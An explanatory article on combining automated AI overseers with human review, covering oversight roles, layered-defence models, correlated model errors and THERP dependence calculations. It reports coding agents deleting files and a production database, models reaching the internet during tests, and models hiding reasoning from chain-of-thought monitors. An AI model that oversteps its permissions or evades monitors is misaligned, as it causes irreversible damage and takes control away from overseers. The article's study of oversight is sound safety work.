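# Automated oversight of AI and human review as layered safety controls

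## What automated and human oversight are, and how they are layered

Oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. People or other programs can do this work, or they can share it in layers, where each layer is a check meant to stop harm that the others let through. Aircraft, power stations and chemical plants have run for decades under a mix of automatic controls and human operators, and most of what researchers know about how people supervise machines comes from these settings.

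Coding agents now raise the same problem in ordinary office work. These AI systems take a task in plain words and carry it out by running commands on a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match those it took to be old, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

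Depending on the settings, Claude Code may ask the user to approve the command before running it. If the user has turned off these requests, the deletion runs without one. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the command against a set of rules and what the user asked for, then allows or blocks it. It would block this deletion because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

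The second model is an automated overseer, a program (often itself an AI model) that checks another system's actions or outputs and can flag or block them. Any such check, by a program or a person, has a miss rate, which is the share of dangerous or wrong cases it lets through, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks. Lowering one tends to raise the other. For example, an overseer that blocked every deletion would miss no dangerous ones, but it would also prevent people from using the agent to tidy up a project.

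An automated oversight body is a standing arrangement, inside a firm or for a regulator, in which automated overseers monitor many systems and enforce rules on them. In fully autonomous AI governance, AI systems decide individual cases and enforce the results without a person deciding. Claude Code does this on a small scale. When the agent runs unattended, there is no user to consult, so the software ends the process itself after repeated blocks. People at Anthropic still wrote the default rules, which shows that people can set the limits of a system without deciding any of its cases.

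### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, describe three roles a person can have in overseeing an AI system, each with very different demands on that person.

A human in the loop must approve each action or decision before it takes effect. The system waits, so in principle the person can take as long as the case needs, but in practice the number of cases limits the time for each one. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight work. The person also needs to know enough about the case to disagree with the system's output, and needs the power to block the action or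 decision. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses the phrase "veneer of human oversight" for systems that include someone to tick a box but leave no room for that person's judgment.

A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can intervene. The main difficulty is time. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a September 2026 Reddit post, since deleted, in which a developer reported that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment and mistook links to other folders for real folders, so it followed them into the live files. Someone watching would have had less than two minutes to notice that a routine job had gone wrong, work out why, and stop it. To do that, they would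 need an up-to-date sense of what normal behaviour looks like and permission to act before explaining why. The EDPS checklist calls this permission "stop-the-line" authority, which lets the operator halt the whole system on suspicion, without risk of reprisal.

A human in command sets the goals, limits and rules and reviews results in aggregate, but does not handle individual cases. This work takes days or weeks and depends more on knowing how the system fails across many cases than on the details of any one. The person also needs more authority, because they must be able to change the rules or withdraw the system. Organisations do not always grant that authority. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated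 Decision-Making* (2025).

### Five ways of combining layers

People and automated overseers can be put together in many ways. Five arrangements cover most of them.

1. A human gate after an automated gate. The program blocks what it recognises as dangerous, and a person must approve whatever remains. It is for actions serious enough that one check will not do. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves.

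2. Escalation of flagged cases. A person sees only the cases that the automated overseer has flagged or is unsure of. It is for saving human attention for the cases most likely to need it. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that passes an application to an official when the applicant's income records conflict with the declared income. It also warns against assuming that systems will recognise such cases, because many cannot judge the limits of their own competence. A dangerous case that the program takes for a safe one never reaches the person at all.

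3. Random sampling after the fact. A person reviews a random share of finished decisions, including those that nothing flagged. It is for estimating the miss rate and finding kinds of error that no rule anticipates. The EDPS checklist mentions a sample of 10% of logged decisions, with favourable and unfavourable outcomes both represented. Sampling comes too late to help in the case under review.

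4. Human appeal. Someone affected by a decision asks a person to reconsider it. It is for putting right individual wrongs, often with facts that the system never had. It depends on people knowing that a decision was made about them, and on the harm being reversible.

5. An automatic stop that can overrule a person. The program refuses certain actions whatever the person says. It is for limits that should hold even when the person is too slow, tired, mistaken or deceived. Anthropic's "hard denies" work roughly like this: the classifier never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and an organisation can add prohibitions that hold even when its own users ask for an exception. For the built-in ban, though, a user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

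An override occurs when a person reverses an automated decision or an automated system reverses a person's decision. Examples include an approver rejecting a command and an automatic stop blocking a command the approver accepted.

Manheim and Homewood would call only some of these arrangements oversight. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during an event, and "oversight" for review afterwards or policy-level work. By their definitions, an approval gate is control, while sampling and appeal are oversight. Most writers use "oversight" for all of these. This is convenient, but if a rule requires oversight without specifying the kind, an organization may set up a complaints procedure when the drafters wanted a way to stop the system.

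### A working definition of human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law to define human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

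The word "deliberate" excludes a colleague who happens to notice a mistake, since oversight requires someone who has the job and the training for it. The definition also treats automated overseers as support for human work, so a program that blocks commands with nobody monitoring it is a safety device, and human oversight has to come from somewhere else.

The paper's main example is a hospital tool that examines CT scans of the head for bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency doctor uses its output to make a diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues place at least three kinds of oversight around this task:

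- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. A radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on a particular patient.
- Systemic oversight looks at many cases together and changes the system or the way people use it. A designer watches for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance, and eventually retrains the model.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

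One person may hold several of these roles. The radiologist who overrides a false positive is both using the tool and overseeing it. If she reports a pattern of false positives, she also provides evidence for systemic oversight. The paper describes compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but that fits poorly with its own example of ordering a model's retraining, which is slow. Real-time oversight corresponds roughly to a human in or on the loop, and systemic and compliance oversight to a human in command.

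At each level the overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and this loop can fail at any step. The overseers may not receive the relevant information, or may miss or misread it. They may understand the problem but lack the authority or skill to act, or find that no workable intervention exists. The paper also distinguishes three standards of success. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, in which the person picks out wrong outputs while the system is still running. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person and machine together do better than either would alone, and an arrangement that achieves handover can still fall short of it.

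### Layers with holes

People usually picture layered defence as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account, and *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces its development over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a version written for doctors, describes a hazardous technology as having many defensive layers. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others rely on people or procedures. Every layer has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no damage. An accident happens when holes in many layers line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

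Reason gives two sources for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by earlier decisions of designers, managers and writers of procedures. They can lie dormant for years, but an organisation can find and repair them before an accident.

The loss of PocketOS's data in April 2026 involved both an active failure and latent conditions. PocketOS runs a platform for rental businesses. A coding agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. The deletion was the active failure, made by an AI agent instead of the human operator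 in Reason's account. PocketOS's Jer Crane put more weight on the conditions that allowed it, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports. The hosting company's interface let one call erase a storage volume without confirmation. The backups appeared to be a second layer of protection, but they were on the same volume as the live data and were deleted with it.

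The picture can mislead because it suggests that the holes in different slices are unrelated. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, uses surgery on the wrong side of the body to show how they can be related. Hospitals label the side on the X-ray, have the surgeon sign the site on first meeting the patient, and check the record again in the operating room. An emergency can defeat all three checks at once, because the technician hurries and mislabels the film, the patient is unconscious, and the surgeon arrives with no time to check. Dependence is how much one layer's failure raises the chance that the next will fail. Without an estimate of it, the number of layers is a poor guide to how many errors will get through. Two checks that each miss one case in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if they fail independently.

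### What automation does to the human layer

Automation itself causes some of the weaknesses in the human layer. Bainbridge (1983) explained how in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from process plants and flight decks. Designers may consider the operator unreliable and try to automate the job, but they leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate. The operator must monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. These interventions are rare and difficult, and automation has removed the daily work that used to prepare operators for them.

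Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer have them. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people build and keep it by acting and seeing the results. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this, and arrives when something is already wrong and the task needs more skill than usual.

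People cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens, so monitoring requires an alarm, and someone must then notice if the alarm fails. The owner installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owner chose the computer because human judgment was inadequate, the operator has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". She was writing about controllers whose rules someone could state in full. AI models are harder to check because their workings are opaque and their performance can drift.

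Bainbridge recommends practice at the controls in every shift or, failing that, on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice. If a process can fail within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the plant.

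The sources disagree about introducing artificial faults, a popular way to keep operators alert. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise the computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the computer. The EDPS checklist recommends regular simulated anomalies, provided that they do not impair the operators' work or affect the people whose cases are being decided. The two positions are compatible if operators know that drills occur and can tell afterwards which faults were real.

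Two further weaknesses affect people who still have their skills. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It comes from trust in the machine, so it can affect even the first decision of the day. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from having to approve many similar requests, and it can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the machine.

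## Automated oversight bodies: proposals, objections and tests

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic investigated whether its models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each session, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company found these in August while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident.

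Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reviewing the flagged transcripts by hand would have been impractical, taking one person more than 70 years of full-time work at one minute each. But the earlier automated search had left a gap, which was discovered only because the company was preparing files for outsiders.

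### Guardian agents inside firms

The research and advisory company Gartner calls AI programs that supervise other AI programs "guardian agents". Its June 2025 forecast divided them into reviewers, which check a system's output; monitors, which track what agents do so that a person or another program can follow up; and protectors, which change or block an agent's actions as it works. Gartner expected them to take 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030, though a market forecast is better evidence of demand than of effectiveness. Its analyst Avivah Litan argued that people cannot keep up with errors and attacks once many agents communicate at machine speed.

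AI developers already use automated oversight. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a typical arrangement in which one advanced agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them. For Anthropic's internal use of its own models, the company's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both automated monitoring after the fact and measures that can block an action. The blocking measures include classifiers and closed environments, called sandboxes, that restrict what an agent can reach.

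People usually review a case after a monitoring program has flagged it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which an agent had reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that, so most of the delay came after the case had reached a person. An automatic stop could have ended the run at the first alarm, but a firm that did this with every alarm would lose work from harmless runs. With 100,000 runs a day and a false alarm rate of 1%, it would stop about 1,000 harmless runs daily.

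### Supervisory agents for a financial regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Its board asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommended that the FCA consider building an "agentic supervisory model". The decision rests with the FCA's board and executives.

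Supervision today is mostly periodic and based on documents. A firm works out what a rule requires, assembles evidence and submits a return. A supervisor then compares the return with the FCA's expectations and asks further questions. Under Mills's proposal, AI agents could sort these submissions, test the evidence, draft requests for information and keep logs of open issues. Across the market, they could search trading data for signs of abuse, compare complaints and prices between firms, and scan promotions for new kinds of fraud.

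Mills sets the limit using a five-level scale. At the operator level, a person uses AI as a tool, and at the collaborator level, the two plan and act together. At the consultant level, the AI recommends and the person decides. At the approver level, the AI prepares actions for a person to authorise, and at the observer level, it acts continuously within agreed limits while a person watches the outcomes. Mills would have the FCA go as far as the approver level in its own work, but no further. Human supervisors would keep the decisions on intervention and enforcement. The FCA could still automate routine, lower-risk processes, so the protection depends partly on who decides what counts as routine.

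An approver has the usual weaknesses of a human in the loop. For example, a supervisor who receives a well-drafted finding with the evidence attached has little reason to look for what the agent left out.

Mills argues that automation could save time and also reveal problems that no single bank can see. When an update changes the behaviour of a model that many banks use, each bank may notice only a shift too small to act on. Seeing the pattern requires data from all the banks, so extra compliance staff at each one would not reveal it. The FCA would need firms to supply structured data almost continuously, which smaller firms may find hard. Mills also warns that the FCA will have to adjust its tolerances, because a regulator that sees every small deviation may discourage reasonable risk-taking.

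### Circuit breakers for a market of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose automating more of the enforcement. They start from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, will first appear as a network of specialised agents. The agents would trade services inside a controlled market with guarded channels to the outside world. The market would have four layers of defence: its own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and outside regulation.

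Much of the enforcement would be automatic. Circuit breakers would slow or halt activity when monitors detected, for example, a sudden jump in transactions between agents. The response could start with higher fees or rate limits for particular agents and escalate to a pause on all non-essential activity. For complex work, an "AI judge" would decide whether an agent had fulfilled its contract, and payment would depend on the verdict. An agent taking on high-consequence work would first deposit a bond, which it would automatically lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The bond is a small example of fully autonomous AI governance in a scheme that otherwise keeps people involved.

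People would check outputs such as payments and running code before these affected real-world systems. Several independent bodies, possibly staffed by certified professionals, would have authority to investigate incidents and intervene. Tomašev and colleagues think human approval is probably necessary but may not be enough, since a highly capable system might manipulate reviewers or send them more than they can check. They acknowledge that many of their measures still need developing, so there is no record yet of how the layers perform together.

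### Speed, volume and consistency

All three arrangements treat human review as a bottleneck. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to interact far more often than people can follow, and conclude that automated systems may need some power to interrupt the agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), describes a clear risk that people who formally make the final decision will eventually start rubber-stamping the AI's suggestions. If that happens, human review slows the system down without making it safer.

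The agents' speed is partly a design choice, though. Tomašev and colleagues suggest small taxes on interactions between agents and slow, monitored gateways between parts of the market. An operator who can slow the agents down has less need for an overseer that works at their pace. Competition makes this hard to sustain, because less careful agents may drive out those that safety checks make slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues would counter this with safety certificates that let careful agents charge more.

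Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued for consistency in their 2021 book *Noise*. At one insurance company, underwriters who priced the same case independently differed by a median of 55%, where executives had expected about 10%. A fixed formula would have given the same case the same price every time. Language models are less consistent than a formula, since Reed and colleagues describe the precise response of a generative model as unpredictable and irreproducible. An overseer built on one may still be more consistent than a tired reviewer, but its owner has to establish that by running the same cases through it repeatedly. A consistent overseer will also repeat any mistake it makes everywhere it is used.

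### Who checks the checker

An automated overseer can fail like any other program, so it needs a check, and that check needs one too. Tomašev and colleagues face this regress in their proposal for AI judges. They want independent bodies to provide the judges, secure them against manipulation and assess their performance strictly, but someone then has to assess those bodies.

In practice the regress can stop early, because checking an overseer takes much less work than doing its job. A person can review a random sample of its decisions and also plant cases with known answers among those it handles. Sampling works worst for rare and serious failures. If one case in a million is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none. Planted cases can test for some of these failures, but only those that somebody has already thought of.

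Any such check also needs records that the agent could not have altered. Rein argues that developers should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted input, and should protect the systems that record and display it as they would any security-critical infrastructure. Agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their logs and reasoning, which made their misbehaviour much easier to notice, but Rein does not expect this to last without such protection.

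The same question applies to people if they make the final check. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and it discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to such staff. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic's ability to revoke that authority seems the most serious problem, since more staff and stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not give METR the power to stop anything.

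Anthropic's *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Claude may well catch mistakes in the assessment, but its review is not independent evidence because the assessment covers its own model family.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

In Anthropic's search, the same developer made the reviewer and the systems under review. A firm might try to avoid shared blind spots by buying its overseer from another developer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this idea by comparing more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models guessed at random among the three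 wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time.

Models with the same developer or architecture were more likely to share errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither, so switching suppliers helps less than one might expect. The 60% figure measures agreement on test questions, not how often an overseer would miss an agent deleting files. Shared errors matter most where the overseer has to judge whether an answer is true, because an overseer that makes the same error will approve the answer.

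A related problem is that language models can favour their own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, judge summaries of news articles, some of which the models had written. The models tended to prefer their own. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own text from that of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing, the preference grew as recognition improved, which suggests that recognition is part of the cause.

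Goel and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the favouritism extends to models that merely resemble the judge. It measured similarity by how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable. Newer models have replaced the ones in all three studies, so the exact figures are out of date, but given that trend, there is little reason to expect the problem to have gone away.

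Shared errors can also spread across a whole industry. Reed and colleagues give the example of AI systems that monitor online content and converge on a wrong view of what speech a platform should leave alone. A human moderator with a mistaken view affects only the posts they handle.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same worry about the methods developers use to make models safe. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the risk stays at one in ten, which is ten times the risk of using a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. Real techniques fall somewhere between these extremes.

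Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims during training, or AI systems colluding. Three of the cheaper techniques train a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or on labels from a weaker supervisor. These share almost all their failure modes because they build on the same training process and depend on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, while representation engineering changes how concepts such as honesty work inside the model. They still share one weakness, which is that a model may behave well in training and then generalise from it in dangerous ways.

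Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It does not measure how often anything fails. They leave monitoring out of their comparison, treating it as different enough from the techniques they compare to be a promising addition. That supports adding an automated overseer, but two of the seven conditions also apply to the overseer. It must not collude with the system it watches, and it must be able to tell good work from bad when it could not have done the work itself.

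### Responsibility and capture

When an automated overseer lets something through, it may be unclear who should be held responsible. Regulation usually assumes that a firm's staff know the risks of their work and can control them. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI weakens both assumptions, and the supply chain weakens them further. A model's developer knows its limitations but not how customers will use it, while the firm using it knows the setting but may never learn of the limitations. If the overseer comes from another supplier, that supplier is one more party with only partial knowledge.

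European regulators have not accepted a system's autonomy as an excuse for the harm it causes. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority held that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. Tomašev and colleagues would make the responsible party easier to find by tying each agent's identity to a verified legal owner. Both approaches settle who is liable, but they do much less to ensure that the liable party understands the system well enough to prevent harm.

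Liability can discourage oversight, because a firm that monitors its agents closely creates evidence of what it knew and when, and it could plausibly claim ignorance if it barely monitored them. Reed and colleagues expect firms to prefer ignorance when they would learn of a problem too late to prevent harm but early enough to be held responsible. A regulator that wants automated oversight to work therefore cannot let each firm choose how much it records.

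Another danger is that whoever controls an agent market's circuit breakers, identity registry and AI judges has great power over everyone in it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture this infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon. They want several independent bodies to share the oversight, but concede that some enforcement has to be central. They also want to hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, so that agents cannot stay just below the threshold. But this secrecy would make it harder for the owner of a blocked agent to show that the block was a mistake.

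Dependence on a few suppliers can cause harm even if nobody seizes control. Mills warns, as do Reed and colleagues, that financial firms relying on the same models and infrastructure could fail together. If the FCA's supervisory agents ran on those models too, a fault could affect the firms and their supervisor at the same time. Keeping enforcement with people, as Mills recommends, would at least stop a faulty or captured agent from imposing penalties by itself.

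### Models that are harder to monitor

Overseers can judge an AI system only by the evidence they can see. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Some of the most useful evidence is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. In May 2026, AISI warned in a report that drew on 25 expert interviews that advances in AI capabilities could erode oversight (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*).

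In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported tests of new models before their release in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make the models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. One test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may therefore have no written reasoning to check on problems of that difficulty.

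Recent models were also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when researchers asked them to, although the tests do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. Monitors sometimes failed in tests by both AISI and METR, although METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that current models would find Anthropic's monitors very hard to fool. AISI still considers monitoring useful and does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning. An oversight body that relies on reading agents' reasoning may therefore become less accurate with each new generation of models, even if nobody changes the overseer.

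### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews show what outside reviewers can add to a company's automated monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training.

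They were much less satisfied with the evidence. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

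A second review in November drew on far more information, including extensive non-public data, but covered a different part of the report, on the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but this time METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If limited capability is the main reason for the low risk, that reassurance weakens as the models improve, and safety depends more on the monitoring that METR found inadequate in October.

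## How much protection a second layer adds

If an automated overseer misses too many dangerous actions, a person can check the actions it approves. How much this helps depends on how well the person catches the dangerous actions the overseer missed, which may be harder to spot than dangerous actions in general.

Suppose the program misses 10% of dangerous actions, and the reviewer would also miss 10% when working alone. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, the program misses 100, which go to the reviewer. If the reviewer misses 10 of these, the two layers together miss 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If the 100 are unusually hard to recognize and the reviewer misses half of them, the two layers together miss 5%.

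The joint miss rate is the program's miss rate, m1, multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate on the actions that the program missed. If the two fail independently, the reviewer's miss rate on those actions is the same as when working alone, m2, so the joint rate is m1 × m2. If the reviewer is more likely to miss an action when the program has missed it, the joint rate is higher than m1 × m2.

The automated check and the human reviewer can fail together even if they never communicate, because some cases are harder than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the value of combining methods depends on how good each one is and on the statistical dependence between them. For example, suppose half of all dangerous actions are easy to catch and each check misses 1% of them, while the other half are hard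 and each check misses 19%. Each check misses 10% overall, but both miss the same action 1.8% of the time. This is nearly double the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates, because most of the actions the automated check misses are also hard for the reviewer.

### THERP and its five levels of dependence

Nuclear engineers needed a way to quantify this. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which grew out of work on nuclear weapons at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in Sandia's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published in final form in 1983.

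THERP has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the probability that a task fails given that the previous task failed. The table applies the equations to two checks, with a 10% miss rate for the program and either 10% or 1% for the reviewer.

| Dependence | Reviewer's miss rate after the program has missed | Degree of dependence, a | Joint miss rate if m2 = 0.1 | Joint miss rate if m2 = 0.01 |
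|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19 × m2) / 20 | 0.05 | 0.0145 | 0.006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6 × m2) / 7 | 0.143 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| High | (1 + m2) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.051 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five equations into one. Applied to two checks, it gives:

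joint miss rate = m1 × (a + (1 − a) × m2)

One way to read this is that the reviewer is certain to miss a share a of the cases the program misses, and does as well as usual on the rest. The joint miss rate therefore cannot fall below a × m1, however good the reviewer is. At moderate dependence, switching to a reviewer who makes a tenth as many mistakes lowers the joint miss rate only from 2.3% to 1.5%. Keeping the original reviewer and reducing dependence from moderate to low has about the same effect.

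The dependence levels have a weak basis. In a 1980 draft of the handbook for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, Swain and Guttmann said they picked the intermediate values to give "believable answers". They had tried placing them a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from independence to complete dependence, but this made the step from zero to low dependence much too large. A logarithmic scale produced joint error rates that looked unrealistically small. They called the values they chose interim, but according to Yang and Park, analysts have now used them unchanged for more than four decades.

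Analysts also have to judge which level of dependence applies. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, say there are no cut-and-dried rules for this. The 1980 draft illustrates the levels with a tax return. If a taxpayer adds up a column of figures twice in the same way, the dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes it low, though not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic essentially independent, but the taxpayer will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again.

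If a taxpayer gives an accountant false but believable expenses, the accountant depends completely on the taxpayer, because there is nothing to check the figures against. A person who reviews an AI agent's work using only the agent's own summary is in much the same position.

Shared inputs can make it far more likely that all the layers fail together. Swain and Guttmann's draft describes a technician who calibrates three safety instruments with the same test equipment. If the technician got each instrument wrong independently one time in a hundred, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But one mistake in setting up the equipment throws off all three. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of that mistake at one in a hundred, and assumed that nine times in ten the technician would become suspicious at the second instrument and find the mistake. All three would then be wrong one time in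 a thousand.

### Estimating dependence from data

Yang and Park rearranged the general equation to calculate a, the degree of dependence, from counts of failures. Their data came from student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. For each pair of actions, they compared how often students failed the later action after failing the earlier one with how often they would be expected to fail it anyway. Their eight example pairs had degrees of dependence from about 20% to 100%, above THERP's low and moderate levels. With 20% dependence, two checks that each miss 10% of errors would both miss 2.8% of them.

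These figures probably overstate the usual dependence, because at least one student failed both actions in each of the eight pairs. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 runs, and one of the two values of 100% rests on a single student. Yang and Park had to assume what the error rate would be without dependence, and they describe their results as preliminary. The same student also performed both actions, whereas a program and a reviewer may have less in common.

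A firm could apply the same calculation to its own layers. Suppose it plants 100 dangerous actions and the program misses 10 of them. If the reviewer usually misses 10% of dangerous actions but misses 4 of these 10, the degree of dependence is (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.33. Ten misses are too few for a precise estimate, so the firm would have to plant many more actions.

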